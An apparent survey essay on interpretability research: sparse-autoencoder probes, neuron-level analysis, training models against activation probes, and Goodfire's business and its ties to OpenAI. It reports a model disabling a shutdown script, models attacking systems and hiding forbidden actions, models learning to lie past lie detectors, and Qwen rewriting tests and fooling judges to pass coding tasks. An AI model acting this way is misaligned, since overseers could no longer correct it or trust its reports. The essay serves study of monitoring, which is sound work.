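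The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts. They disguised some harmful requests with *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The hardest test used two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, along with new harmless tasks such as repeating the text in capitals.

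The plain probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE item couldn't fit its training examples. A probe that used about 20 items could, but it did distinctly worse than the plain probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers then trained a plain probe on the reconstruction *Dz* instead of on *h*, and it too did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

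The SAE probes did help to clean the data. They revealed differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples, such as closing brackets, which the researchers then removed. This slightly favoured the plain probes, which might otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets.

In the same year, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, so their findings don't depend on a single, possibly unrepresentative task. They focused on conditions where an SAE might be expected to help, including scarce examples, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but an engineer doesn't know in advance which ones, and adding SAE probes to the available methods brought no consistent improvement. Rakuten's filter may be one of the exceptions, since its SAE probes worked better than plain ones on real messages.

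Samuel Marks, who worked on the auditing game with the planted goal, objected that negative probing results do not show whether SAEs can find things that nobody thought to label, which is their claimed purpose.

The DeepMind researchers accept much of this, and still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling failures. But many people had hoped that SAEs would also recover the concepts a model really uses. A dictionary of those concepts should have contained a few items that captured harmful intent. The result counts against that hope, although it doesn't show whether the SAE missed the concept or the model has no such concept.

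Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and the team made basic research on them a lower priority. This suited Google's products, since plain probes use little enough compute to run on Gemini. But a laboratory with no products could reasonably have drawn the same conclusion from the same results.

### DeepMind turns to proxy tasks

The team drew a broader lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025). They write that they spent much of 2024 on SAEs and would have learned faster by testing them on real tasks than by improving reconstruction and sparsity. They now begin with a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help people prepare for very capable AI. They then choose a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that should indicate progress towards the North Star. A proxy task is good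 enough if success on it would change their minds about how close they are to the North Star.

The auditing game is one example, since finding a planted goal tests whether researchers can understand a model at all. Another is suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The DeepMind team points out that SAEs did not beat simpler steering vectors at this task, despite the work that had gone into them.

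Nanda and colleagues also want researchers to try the easiest method first, even if it ignores the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of maths problems and learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's chain of thought, it suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. A more elaborate method would have failed the standard that Krishnan's argument suggests, because a simple behavioural test had already answered the question.

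The team says it changed direction because full reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already proved useful. It also says AI was advancing quickly, so researchers could now study problems that had once been hypothetical, and very capable systems might arrive fairly soon.

Neither reason is commercial. The post distinguishes its approach from "applied interpretability", which treats a present-day use, such as monitoring for misuse, as the goal. DeepMind values tasks on today's models mainly for what they indicate about later ones. A team told to improve Gemini would have little reason to draw that distinction. But a company's employees might not mention commercial pressure publicly, and they may feel it only indirectly, through what their colleagues find exciting.

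### What proxy tasks might leave out

Anyone who works towards a measure may end up improving only the measure. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss lies that a model doesn't announce. They recommend that researchers keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal, test on different data, and change the task when it stops being informative.

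This advice is sound but hard to follow for deception, because researchers lack confirmed examples of it. Avoiding proxy tasks wouldn't remove the problem, because people also optimised reconstruction error, which was less closely related to anything they wanted.

The objection about short horizons is harder to answer. Newton could not have predicted the eventual uses of mechanics, and a funding committee that required an application within ten years might have turned him down. DeepMind's team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction shows promise, and recommends dropping it if it doesn't. This practice could easily eliminate the kind of work that leads to a basic discovery.

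The team concedes that this "might be true" and wants part of the field to continue open-ended research. It describes the two weeks as a checkpoint at which researchers may consciously decide to go on, and it allows longer for work that is slow by nature. Its main reply is that the field probably has too much curiosity-driven research because many researchers enjoy it, so the next researcher would do more good on a practical problem.

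How many researchers should do practical work depends on what the others are doing. In 2025, DeepMind could point to Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which explored interesting questions freely and used objective tasks mainly to check its findings at the end. Nanda and colleagues considered that team unusually successful. A year later, the team also moved towards nearer goals, which somewhat weakens the case for adding another practical researcher.

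### Anthropic's next 18 months

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's long-term agenda was to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on monitoring for misbehaviour that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

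Lindsey's first reasons concern present problems. Claude and other models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, so Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it publicly. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also says that models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are becoming harder to monitor, which makes monitors that inspect activations more urgent. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's behaviour.

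DeepMind's team changed direction before this year's incidents and before Astra, so they can't explain the whole trend. For DeepMind, slow progress towards full understanding seems to have mattered as much as urgency. Lindsey's reasons rest more on urgency and fit the view that safety work alone can cause such a shift.

Anthropic's reasons are partly commercial. Its models caused the incidents, and it wants customers to trust it, which a public account of what went wrong may help with. But a company concerned only with its reputation could settle for better filters and a reassuring statement. It would have less reason to look for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's output, since finding it may delay a release and missing it has no immediate consequences.

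The team also still does basic research on how models think and generalise, though often at a higher level than single components. For example, the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activations in sentences without showing how the network computes them. Kantamneni, who led the study of 113 datasets, helped develop these autoencoders.

NLAs can have the same problem as SAEs, because their training also rewards reconstruction. But their developers also tested them on the auditing game, a kind of test that researchers were late to run on SAEs. Anthropic still uses SAEs, and work from its fellowship programme in the June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool".

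### The case for reading neurons

In October 2026, while the two laboratories were lowering their ambitions, the commercial company Goodfire published a 26,000-word essay by one of its researchers, Nick Cammarata, arguing that full understanding might be closer than anyone had thought. Cammarata had helped to pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI.

A language model has blocks of neurons, each of which computes one number from the activations *h* and uses it to add a fixed vector:

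*h* + Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and *w*ᵢ is its output vector. This resembles steering, except that the model sets the strength according to the context.

Many researchers gave up on reading neurons directly because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now thinks he and others misread the original evidence.

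Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah's group traced a curve detector. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

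This is probably his best evidence, since superposition predicts more mixing when neurons are scarce. The work behind it also took many months, had no proxy task, and might have been stopped if it had been reviewed after two weeks.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

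Better tools and newer models explain some of the difference, but some may also come from how "one job" is defined. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth "recursive generalization" and doesn't regard it as arbitrary mixing. That seems fair in this case, but someone who looks hard enough can find a connection between almost any two uses of a neuron. Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on the choice of thresholds, and says he kept a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

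### Critics of the essay

Several researchers were unconvinced by the essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind DeepMind's change of direction, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) presents his disagreement as a split in the field, which makes it sound sharper than his remark suggests.

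Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, because they refer to different things. If 10,000 neurons in one layer can influence 10,000 in the next, there are 100 million possible connections. Someone with labels for all 20,000 neurons still wouldn't know which connections matter or what the neurons compute together, and Kästner and Crook's holistic explanation requires that knowledge. Cammarata says that his news is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

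### Testing the neurons

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

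Random text is an easy comparison for a neuron that responds to something specific, such as Colorado. The simulation is a harder test, but it also concerns strong activations, which the researchers find more influential and easier to describe. An auditor would also want to know whether a rare, dangerous behaviour could depend on weak activations. A small rise in average loss can't rule that out, because a behaviour that appears in one text in a million hardly affects the average.

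*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a blog post by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the first measurement on 23 open models, holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, as Goodfire's argument would suggest. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. An investigator would therefore have more to read in a bigger model, even though it is sparser by this measure. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the methods work on closed models with unpublished architectures, although some of the methods probably do.

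Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme asked whether neurons would be useful for safety. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the activations. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

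In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used neurons as ready-made detectors and steering vectors. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons, without labelled examples or a newly trained dictionary. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model.

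These are the sort of comparisons DeepMind's team asks for, and they appeared within about six weeks of the essay. For detection, neurons have much the same weakness as SAEs, since a trained classifier usually outperforms both when labels exist. But the model already contains its neurons, so an auditor facing an unfamiliar model could start at once, without spending money on an SAE that might discard the important information.

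That saving would also matter to a company that works on many customers' models, so Goodfire has a plausible commercial reason to pay for fairly basic research. Its customers can benefit from knowing what neurons do even if nobody understands a whole model. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paid particular attention to Cammarata's work during talks about OpenAI buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

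The company that sells interpretability published the more ambitious programme, while the two laboratory teams moved to more immediate goals, citing safety and slow progress. This is some evidence against the claim that commercial demand draws researchers away from full understanding, though one startup isn't enough to settle the question. Startups also gain from attention, which may encourage this one to state its findings boldly. Commercial incentives more likely distorted the essay's title than the company's choice of what to study, if they distorted either.

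## Training a model on its own internal signals

A company that can detect a fault in a model's activations will want to use the detector to train the fault away. Goodfire did this in early 2026 with *hallucinations*, the false claims that language models present as fact. Many safety researchers object because a detector used in training no longer provides independent evidence about the model. Amodei had this worry in mind when he compared interpretability to a held-out test, and Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". Product and safety teams both want to use these detectors, but training on one to improve a product may make it less reliable for checking safety.

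### Teaching a model to correct itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire trained Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, can check factual claims with web search, but each check is expensive and one long answer may contain dozens of claims. The researchers therefore had Gemini label a limited set of examples and trained probes to imitate its labels.

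Suppose Gemma writes that a treaty dates from 1871, when the right year is 1874. One probe marks the words that make a checkable claim, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the probability is high enough, Gemma receives a separate prompt asking whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and writes a short passage to match. A retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, while a correction must also supply the right year, so the researchers trained a separate probe to score each. The reward is

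reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma, acting as a judge, supplies the first two numbers. Because the three numbers are multiplied, a garbled passage gets a low reward even if the probe gives it a high score. Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so the researchers also adjusted the rewards to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

### Why the probes read the original model

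During training, the reward probes do not read the activations of the model that is learning. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each passage, and the probes score the copy's activations. Let *y* be the passage, *h*₀(*y*) the activations of the frozen copy, *h*_θ(*y*) those of the model in training, and *s* the probe's score. The researchers could have rewarded either

*s*(*h*_θ(*y*)) or *s*(*h*₀(*y*))

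If the score is computed from the activations of the model being trained, training can raise it by improving the passage or by changing how the model represents the same passage internally. The researchers instead computed it from a copy's activations, so only the passage affects the score. Training might still produce wording that scores well on the copy without being a good correction, but disguising the model's own activations would not raise the score.

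The drawback of this protection is that the frozen copy can't reveal why the trained model wrote a correction. The copy can still help judge whether the correction looks right, because the correction is in the text. But if training gave the model a hidden goal, that goal would be in the new weights, which the copy doesn't have.

### Fewer hallucinations at a ninetieth of the cost

The full system reduced hallucinations in Gemma's answers by 58%. Training accounts for only part of this reduction. Without help from the probes, the trained model hallucinated 10% less. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting retractions and corrections into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The last 13 points came from the errors those passages fixed. With the same monitoring and a chance to correct itself while writing, the untrained Gemma hallucinated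 roughly 31% less. The 58% also depends on generating 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to pick one.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. This gives a company that wants more accurate answers a strong reason to train on probes.

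The researchers then checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's, and the success rates were almost identical. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run. The probes that flag false claims, which training had not directly optimised against, caught 56–61% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85–88% of the claims they flagged were false.

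Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it had not simply become more cautious. Gemini rated the trained model's answer better in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs. But Gemini also labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so anything it consistently misjudges would affect both. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, presents the method as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

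### A second route to the same behaviour

Critics worry that training against a detector can teach a model to evade the detector instead of correcting the fault. Suppose a model can invent a fact through two internal routes, A and B, and a probe measures only A. Training subtracts 2 from the reward whenever the probe fires. Invented facts may also increase the reward, perhaps because readers like detailed answers.

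| What the model does | Reward if invented facts earn 1 | Reward if they earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a fact through route A | 1 − 2 = −1 | −2 |
| Invents a fact through route B | 1 | 0 |
| Invents nothing | 0 | 0 |

If invented facts earn a reward of 1, route B earns the most, so training favours it. The probe stops flagging invented facts while the model goes on producing them. If invented facts earn nothing, route B and honesty earn the same reward, and the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. Goodfire's experiment was closer to the second case because the reward did not favour false claims as such, although a false correction that the probes failed to detect would have earned a reward.

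### How often models evade a detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, deliberately made lying pay. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that contained the truth, such as a company log recording that an app had shown unsuitable content to children, followed by an executive's question about recent problems. A truthful answer earned 1, a lie that a probe missed earned 2, and a lie that it caught earned −1. If the probe catches a share *q* of lies, the average lie earns

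2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*

which is less than 1 when *q* is above one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies would get through should therefore have learned to be honest even against a mediocre detector. Instead, when the probe caught less than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers. They had evidently learned which lies the probe missed.

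The probe in this experiment never read the activations of the model being trained, yet the models still evaded it through their wording. Taking activations from a frozen model therefore doesn't rule out evasion. When Cundy and Gleave penalised departures from the starting model only weakly, the answers collapsed into a template about what "initial reports suggest".

In the same study, models stayed mostly honest under some conditions. A probe that caught more than 90% of lies helped, as did training that kept the model close to an honest starting point. Training on fixed pairs of answers, instead of on the model's own attempts, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. Because the answers are fixed, this kind of training can't reinforce new ways of evading the detector.

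*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* studies cheating in a less artificial setting. A small model, Qwen3-4B, could pass a coding task by rewriting the function that tests its code. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and penalised attempts that a probe or a language-model judge flagged. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. When the penalty came from the probe, the model first learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Later its activations also shifted, so the probe gave the same text a lower score. The penalty alone was enough to cause this, although training gave the model no direct information about how the probe worked.

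A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would hold up. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate, presumably because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to exploit.

A better probe, trained on examples of this particular cheat from three earlier runs, largely suppressed the cheating. But in seven new runs with this probe, its scores were 0.32 lower on the trained model than on the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. A product team would call the probe a success because the model rarely cheats, but a safety team that wanted to use the probe afterwards would find that training had damaged it.

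This complicates an earlier result from the same coding environment. *Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, reported no cheating in three runs with a probe penalty, and its probe was also trained on examples of the cheat. But a low rate of cheating is weak evidence of whether the detector still works.

### Selecting what a model learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes changing what a model learns from each example instead of penalising it afterwards. Suppose the training data contains good mathematics written in pirate speech. Ordinary training teaches both. It does so by computing a *gradient*, which shows how to change the model to fit the example better. An SAE can split the gradient into readable parts. For dictionary item *i*, the size of its part is

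average over tokens of *z*ᵢ (*d*ᵢ · *g*)

where *z*ᵢ is the item's activation, *d*ᵢ its direction and *g* the gradient at that layer. The developer might see one large part labelled "mathematics" and another labelled "pirate speech".

Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't stop the model from learning pirate speech. The training text is still in pirate speech, so learning to produce it still lowers the training loss, and the model learns to do so through a different internal mechanism. Goodfire calls this mistake "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients.

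Steering the model towards pirate speech during training avoids the conflict, because the model then has little to learn from the text except the mathematics.

The evidence for this approach is promising but does not fit the principle neatly. Bhalla and colleagues treat steering, filtering and reward shaping as versions of the same idea, and found that steering and reward shaping reduced broad planted traits more consistently than filtering did. But reward shaping subtracts a detector's score from the reward, so it is effectively a penalty. It may have worked because the model learned from fixed pairs of responses. Cundy and Gleave's models also stayed mostly honest under that condition.

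The coding experiments allow a more direct comparison. The probe's scores no longer drifted when the researchers dropped flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, but Qwen still learned to cheat from attempts that the probe missed.

The same approach worked in a medical chat task with a lower alarm threshold and easier training problems. In that task, the model could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and the approach reduced this flattery to the level of a model trained without that incentive. In a third task, writing biographies, the reward for detail encouraged the model to invent facts, and the probe barely helped. It had caught 68% of the false content in its training data but only about 30% of what the model invented as fabrication became more common. Goodfire's success with hallucinations may therefore be due in large part to a reward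 that didn't encourage them.

### One set of probes for training, another for testing

Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run constantly, but a final audit can use slower, more thorough ones. For example, SAEs might guide training, while AI agents with interpretability tools investigate the finished model. Goodfire acknowledges that the plan is hypothetical and that tools that share assumptions might fail together.

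In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried a simple version of this. They generated several replies to each of thousands of toxic comments and trained Gemma 3 1B to prefer the least toxic. A text classifier chose the preferred replies for one model, a single probe chose them for another, and ten probes chose them for a third. The researchers then tested two probes not used in training and two new ones trained on the finished model. The scores give the chance that a probe ranks a toxic reply above a harmless one.

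| What chose the replies | Toxic replies (23% before training) | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 87% | 77% |
| One probe | 14% | 94% | 93% |
| Ten probes | 15% | 99% | 99% |

Training on probes did little harm to the held-out probes. Training with the text classifier, which never reads activations, harmed them more. The experiment used a very small model and a single run, so the result may not hold up. If it does, keeping a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that it will still work.

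Held-out tools did worse in the coding task. Qwen learned to fool a judge with tricks such as explaining its code at length or printing "All tests passed!". The judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30–34%. All four were language models reading the same text with the same prompt, and they probably shared weaknesses. A second detector needs to make different mistakes from the first, and using a different model doesn't guarantee that.

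*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compares fixed probes with probes updated as the model changed. Models soon evaded the fixed probes and remained harmful. Updated probes made models substantially less harmful and, in a separate experiment, more honest. New probes could then detect harmfulness or dishonesty in these models about as well as in the original models.

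The change in behaviour was sometimes odd. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, but a developer might wonder what the model had learned. The activations still contained information about harmfulness, but this does not show that a probe would catch a model concealing harm on purpose.

### Is the research itself too risky?

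Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that safety teams should study these methods. All training optimises some stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations. Some properties may also be easier to specify from a model's internals than from its outputs, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

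A commenter replies that a developer who trains on behaviour can still inspect the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still inspect the activations, but one who trains on the activations has no deeper level left to inspect. Nanda answers that "activations" covers many tests. More complex probes may still work if linear ones fail, and training against a probe for one concept may leave probes for others intact. The experiments with held-out probes give his argument some support, but the failure of the held-out judges is a reason for caution.

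Nanda was most worried about regularly updated probes because he expected them to push a model towards activations that no probe can read. The Zurich and Tübingen study found the opposite for two traits, at least over fairly short training. Nanda also doubted that interpretability was yet useful enough as a test for losing it to matter much. That argument has weakened somewhat as Anthropic has used internal evidence more in its audits and OpenAI has found reasoning harder to monitor.

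The two sides also disagree about how soon laboratories might adopt such training. Nanda expects changing their training systems to be enough of a nuisance that laboratories would do it only for a large benefit, while another commenter estimates a few days' work. Critics fear that a laboratory with a useful method will assume it is safe until somebody proves otherwise. That fear is fair, but it seems a better argument for restricting use in the most capable models than for stopping experiments on small ones. Such experiments have shown that a probe can suppress cheating and lose its accuracy in the same run.

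### From false dates to hidden goals

The case for training on probes is good for ordinary hallucinations, because a developer can check facts such as the date of a treaty without relying on the probe. If the model evades the probe, the product gets worse and the developer can go back to an earlier version. A frozen copy of the model, a reward that doesn't favour hallucination and regular checks that don't use the probe all make evasion less likely or easier to notice.

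Using internal signals to train against reward hacking is riskier, because the task itself rewards cheating. Developers can still use hidden tests to check whether the code works, and dropping flagged attempts seems less likely to make the probe unreliable than penalising them. But Nanda himself suggests that a model that learns to disguise cheating might also become better at disguising other things. This is a good reason not to treat preventing reward hacking as an ordinary product improvement.

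None of the replies is strong enough to justify training a frontier model against the best available deception detector. Nobody can directly check whether a model has a hidden goal, so if the detector stopped flagging deception, the developer could not tell whether the model had become honest or learned to evade detection. A frozen copy would not contain the goal, and a held-out detector might miss the same deception as the first. Before taking the risk, a developer could plant a goal in a copy of the model, as in Anthropic's auditing game, put the copy through the proposed training, and see whether auditors using other tools can still find the goal.

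## A company that sells interpretability

Goodfire developed several of the methods for training on internal signals, and it has to build a business on such research. *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI* gives the company's mission as solving the technical alignment problem, which roughly means getting powerful AI systems to do what people intend. Goodfire's investors presumably also want a return. The company's products, sales and publications are therefore useful evidence about how commercial demand affects safety research.

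### Investors and products

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors can weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. They can therefore turn down profitable work for the sake of safety, but are not required to.

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025. According to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, it raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The venture firm B Capital led the second round, and the other investors included Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce's investment arm and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Anthropic is also a backer, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

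An early Goodfire product, Ember, let users steer a language model by adjusting its dictionary items. Before releasing it, Goodfire removed the items associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. That was sensible for a public product, but an auditor would want to examine those items, so Goodfire invited safety researchers to apply for access to them.

By February 2026, Goodfire was offering a platform it called a "model design environment", for examining models and their data, changing models' behaviour and monitoring them in use. Goodfire's staff use it alongside customers. The company now markets its platform, Silico, in versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. On the podcast Latent Space, two of its staff emphasised practical advantages, such as probes that add almost no delay and filters that check text token by token.

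### Who the projects were for

Goodfire's best-known projects fall roughly into three groups:

| Purpose | Projects | Customers and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Product quality | Filter for personal data; training that reduces hallucinations | Rakuten, for the filter |
| Science | Signs of Alzheimer's disease in blood; other work in biology and medicine | Prima Mente, Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic |
| Safety | Steering models to find weaknesses; probes for reward hacking; tracing lost safeguards in Olmo models | Haize Labs, for the steering; OpenAI, from November 2026 |

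The Alzheimer's project shows what a scientific customer gets. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) lists Prima Mente, a healthcare startup, as one of Goodfire's first customers. Prima Mente had built a model that detects Alzheimer's from cfDNA, small fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood. Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on fragment length, and the scientific literature had no data on whether length was useful for diagnosis.

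Other scientists can test this finding without trusting Goodfire's tools. They can measure fragments from new patients and see whether length predicts the disease or only reflects how a laboratory handled the original samples. Nobody can check a claim about a model's hidden goal this way.

The categories overlap. Rakuten's filter protects people's privacy, and the study of lost safeguards used a debugging method that Goodfire is building into its product. Some of the company's basic research, such as Cammarata's work on neurons, could serve all three purposes.

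Still, the known customers are mostly in the first two groups. Goodfire's main safety studies before November 2026 used models that anyone can download, and apparently no developer commissioned the studies. This fits the view that commerce can fund safety research, although the money may have come from investors more than from sales. The research also advertises the tools. Readers can request a product demonstration on the web page for Goodfire's study of reward hacking.

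### McGrath's "terrible customers"

In early 2026, Goodfire's essay on intentional design led to a public online exchange between the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, and a critic. The critic expected leading AI developers to be among Goodfire's main customers, and feared they would train their models to satisfy its tools. McGrath thought this highly unlikely because, in purely commercial terms, such companies were "terrible customers".

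He gave three reasons. Any leading developer would want exclusive use of the technology, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. A developer facing that price would have a strong incentive to build the technology itself, which would not be far from its existing expertise. Goodfire's methods would also probably require major changes to a developer's training system, which would be hard to arrange without revealing how the methods worked.

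The argument makes commercial sense but is awkward for a company with Goodfire's mission. McGrath acknowledged that a good technique is worthless unless somebody uses it "when it counts", and that he had not yet worked out how this would happen. He would endorse training a frontier model on internal signals only if researchers had a strong way to keep tests independent of training. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's leaders also agreed that the techniques were immature and probably unsuitable for today's frontier models.

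But McGrath would not promise to refuse leading developers as customers. He wanted to be able to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he considered almost certainly harmless. He also did not rule out techniques that improved alignment while making models only slightly more capable.

The critic thought a leading developer would most likely become a customer by using Goodfire's products or forming a partnership, then buying the company. An acquisition would avoid most of the difficulties McGrath had listed, because the buyer would have exclusive use of the technology and nobody would need to protect it from the buyer. The critic also couldn't see where else investors expected the profits to come from. The versions of Silico for biology and robotics partly answer this, because companies in those fields also build models they need to understand.

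The critic also said Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which restrict what they may say against the company, and had sometimes kept the agreements secret. McGrath called the concern fair and declined to discuss details, but said the company's default paperwork no longer included them. He accepted that Goodfire would lose some trust as a result. Such agreements are a particular problem for a company that audits AI models, because former employees are among the few people who could reveal that it had withheld a finding.

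### OpenAI tries to buy the company

In November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. OpenAI's staff had spent part of the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that period, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times.

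Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable another way. If the report is true, the critic was right that a leading developer would want to buy the company but has so far been wrong about the outcome. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants more than a quick sale, but not strong evidence, because a startup whose value has risen so fast might expect a better offer later.

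OpenAI's interest seems to have come at least partly from a safety problem. The breaches were also bad for its business, so a commercial buyer wanted an explanation of why models had done serious harm, which is roughly what a safety researcher would want. Commercial demand therefore does not always favour common, easily measured faults. However, the breaches were already known, and a company may be less willing to pay for a search for faults that have not yet caused trouble.

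### Goodfire's place among OpenAI's assessors

Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names it as one of four outside assessors, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. In September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the primary audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but says the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

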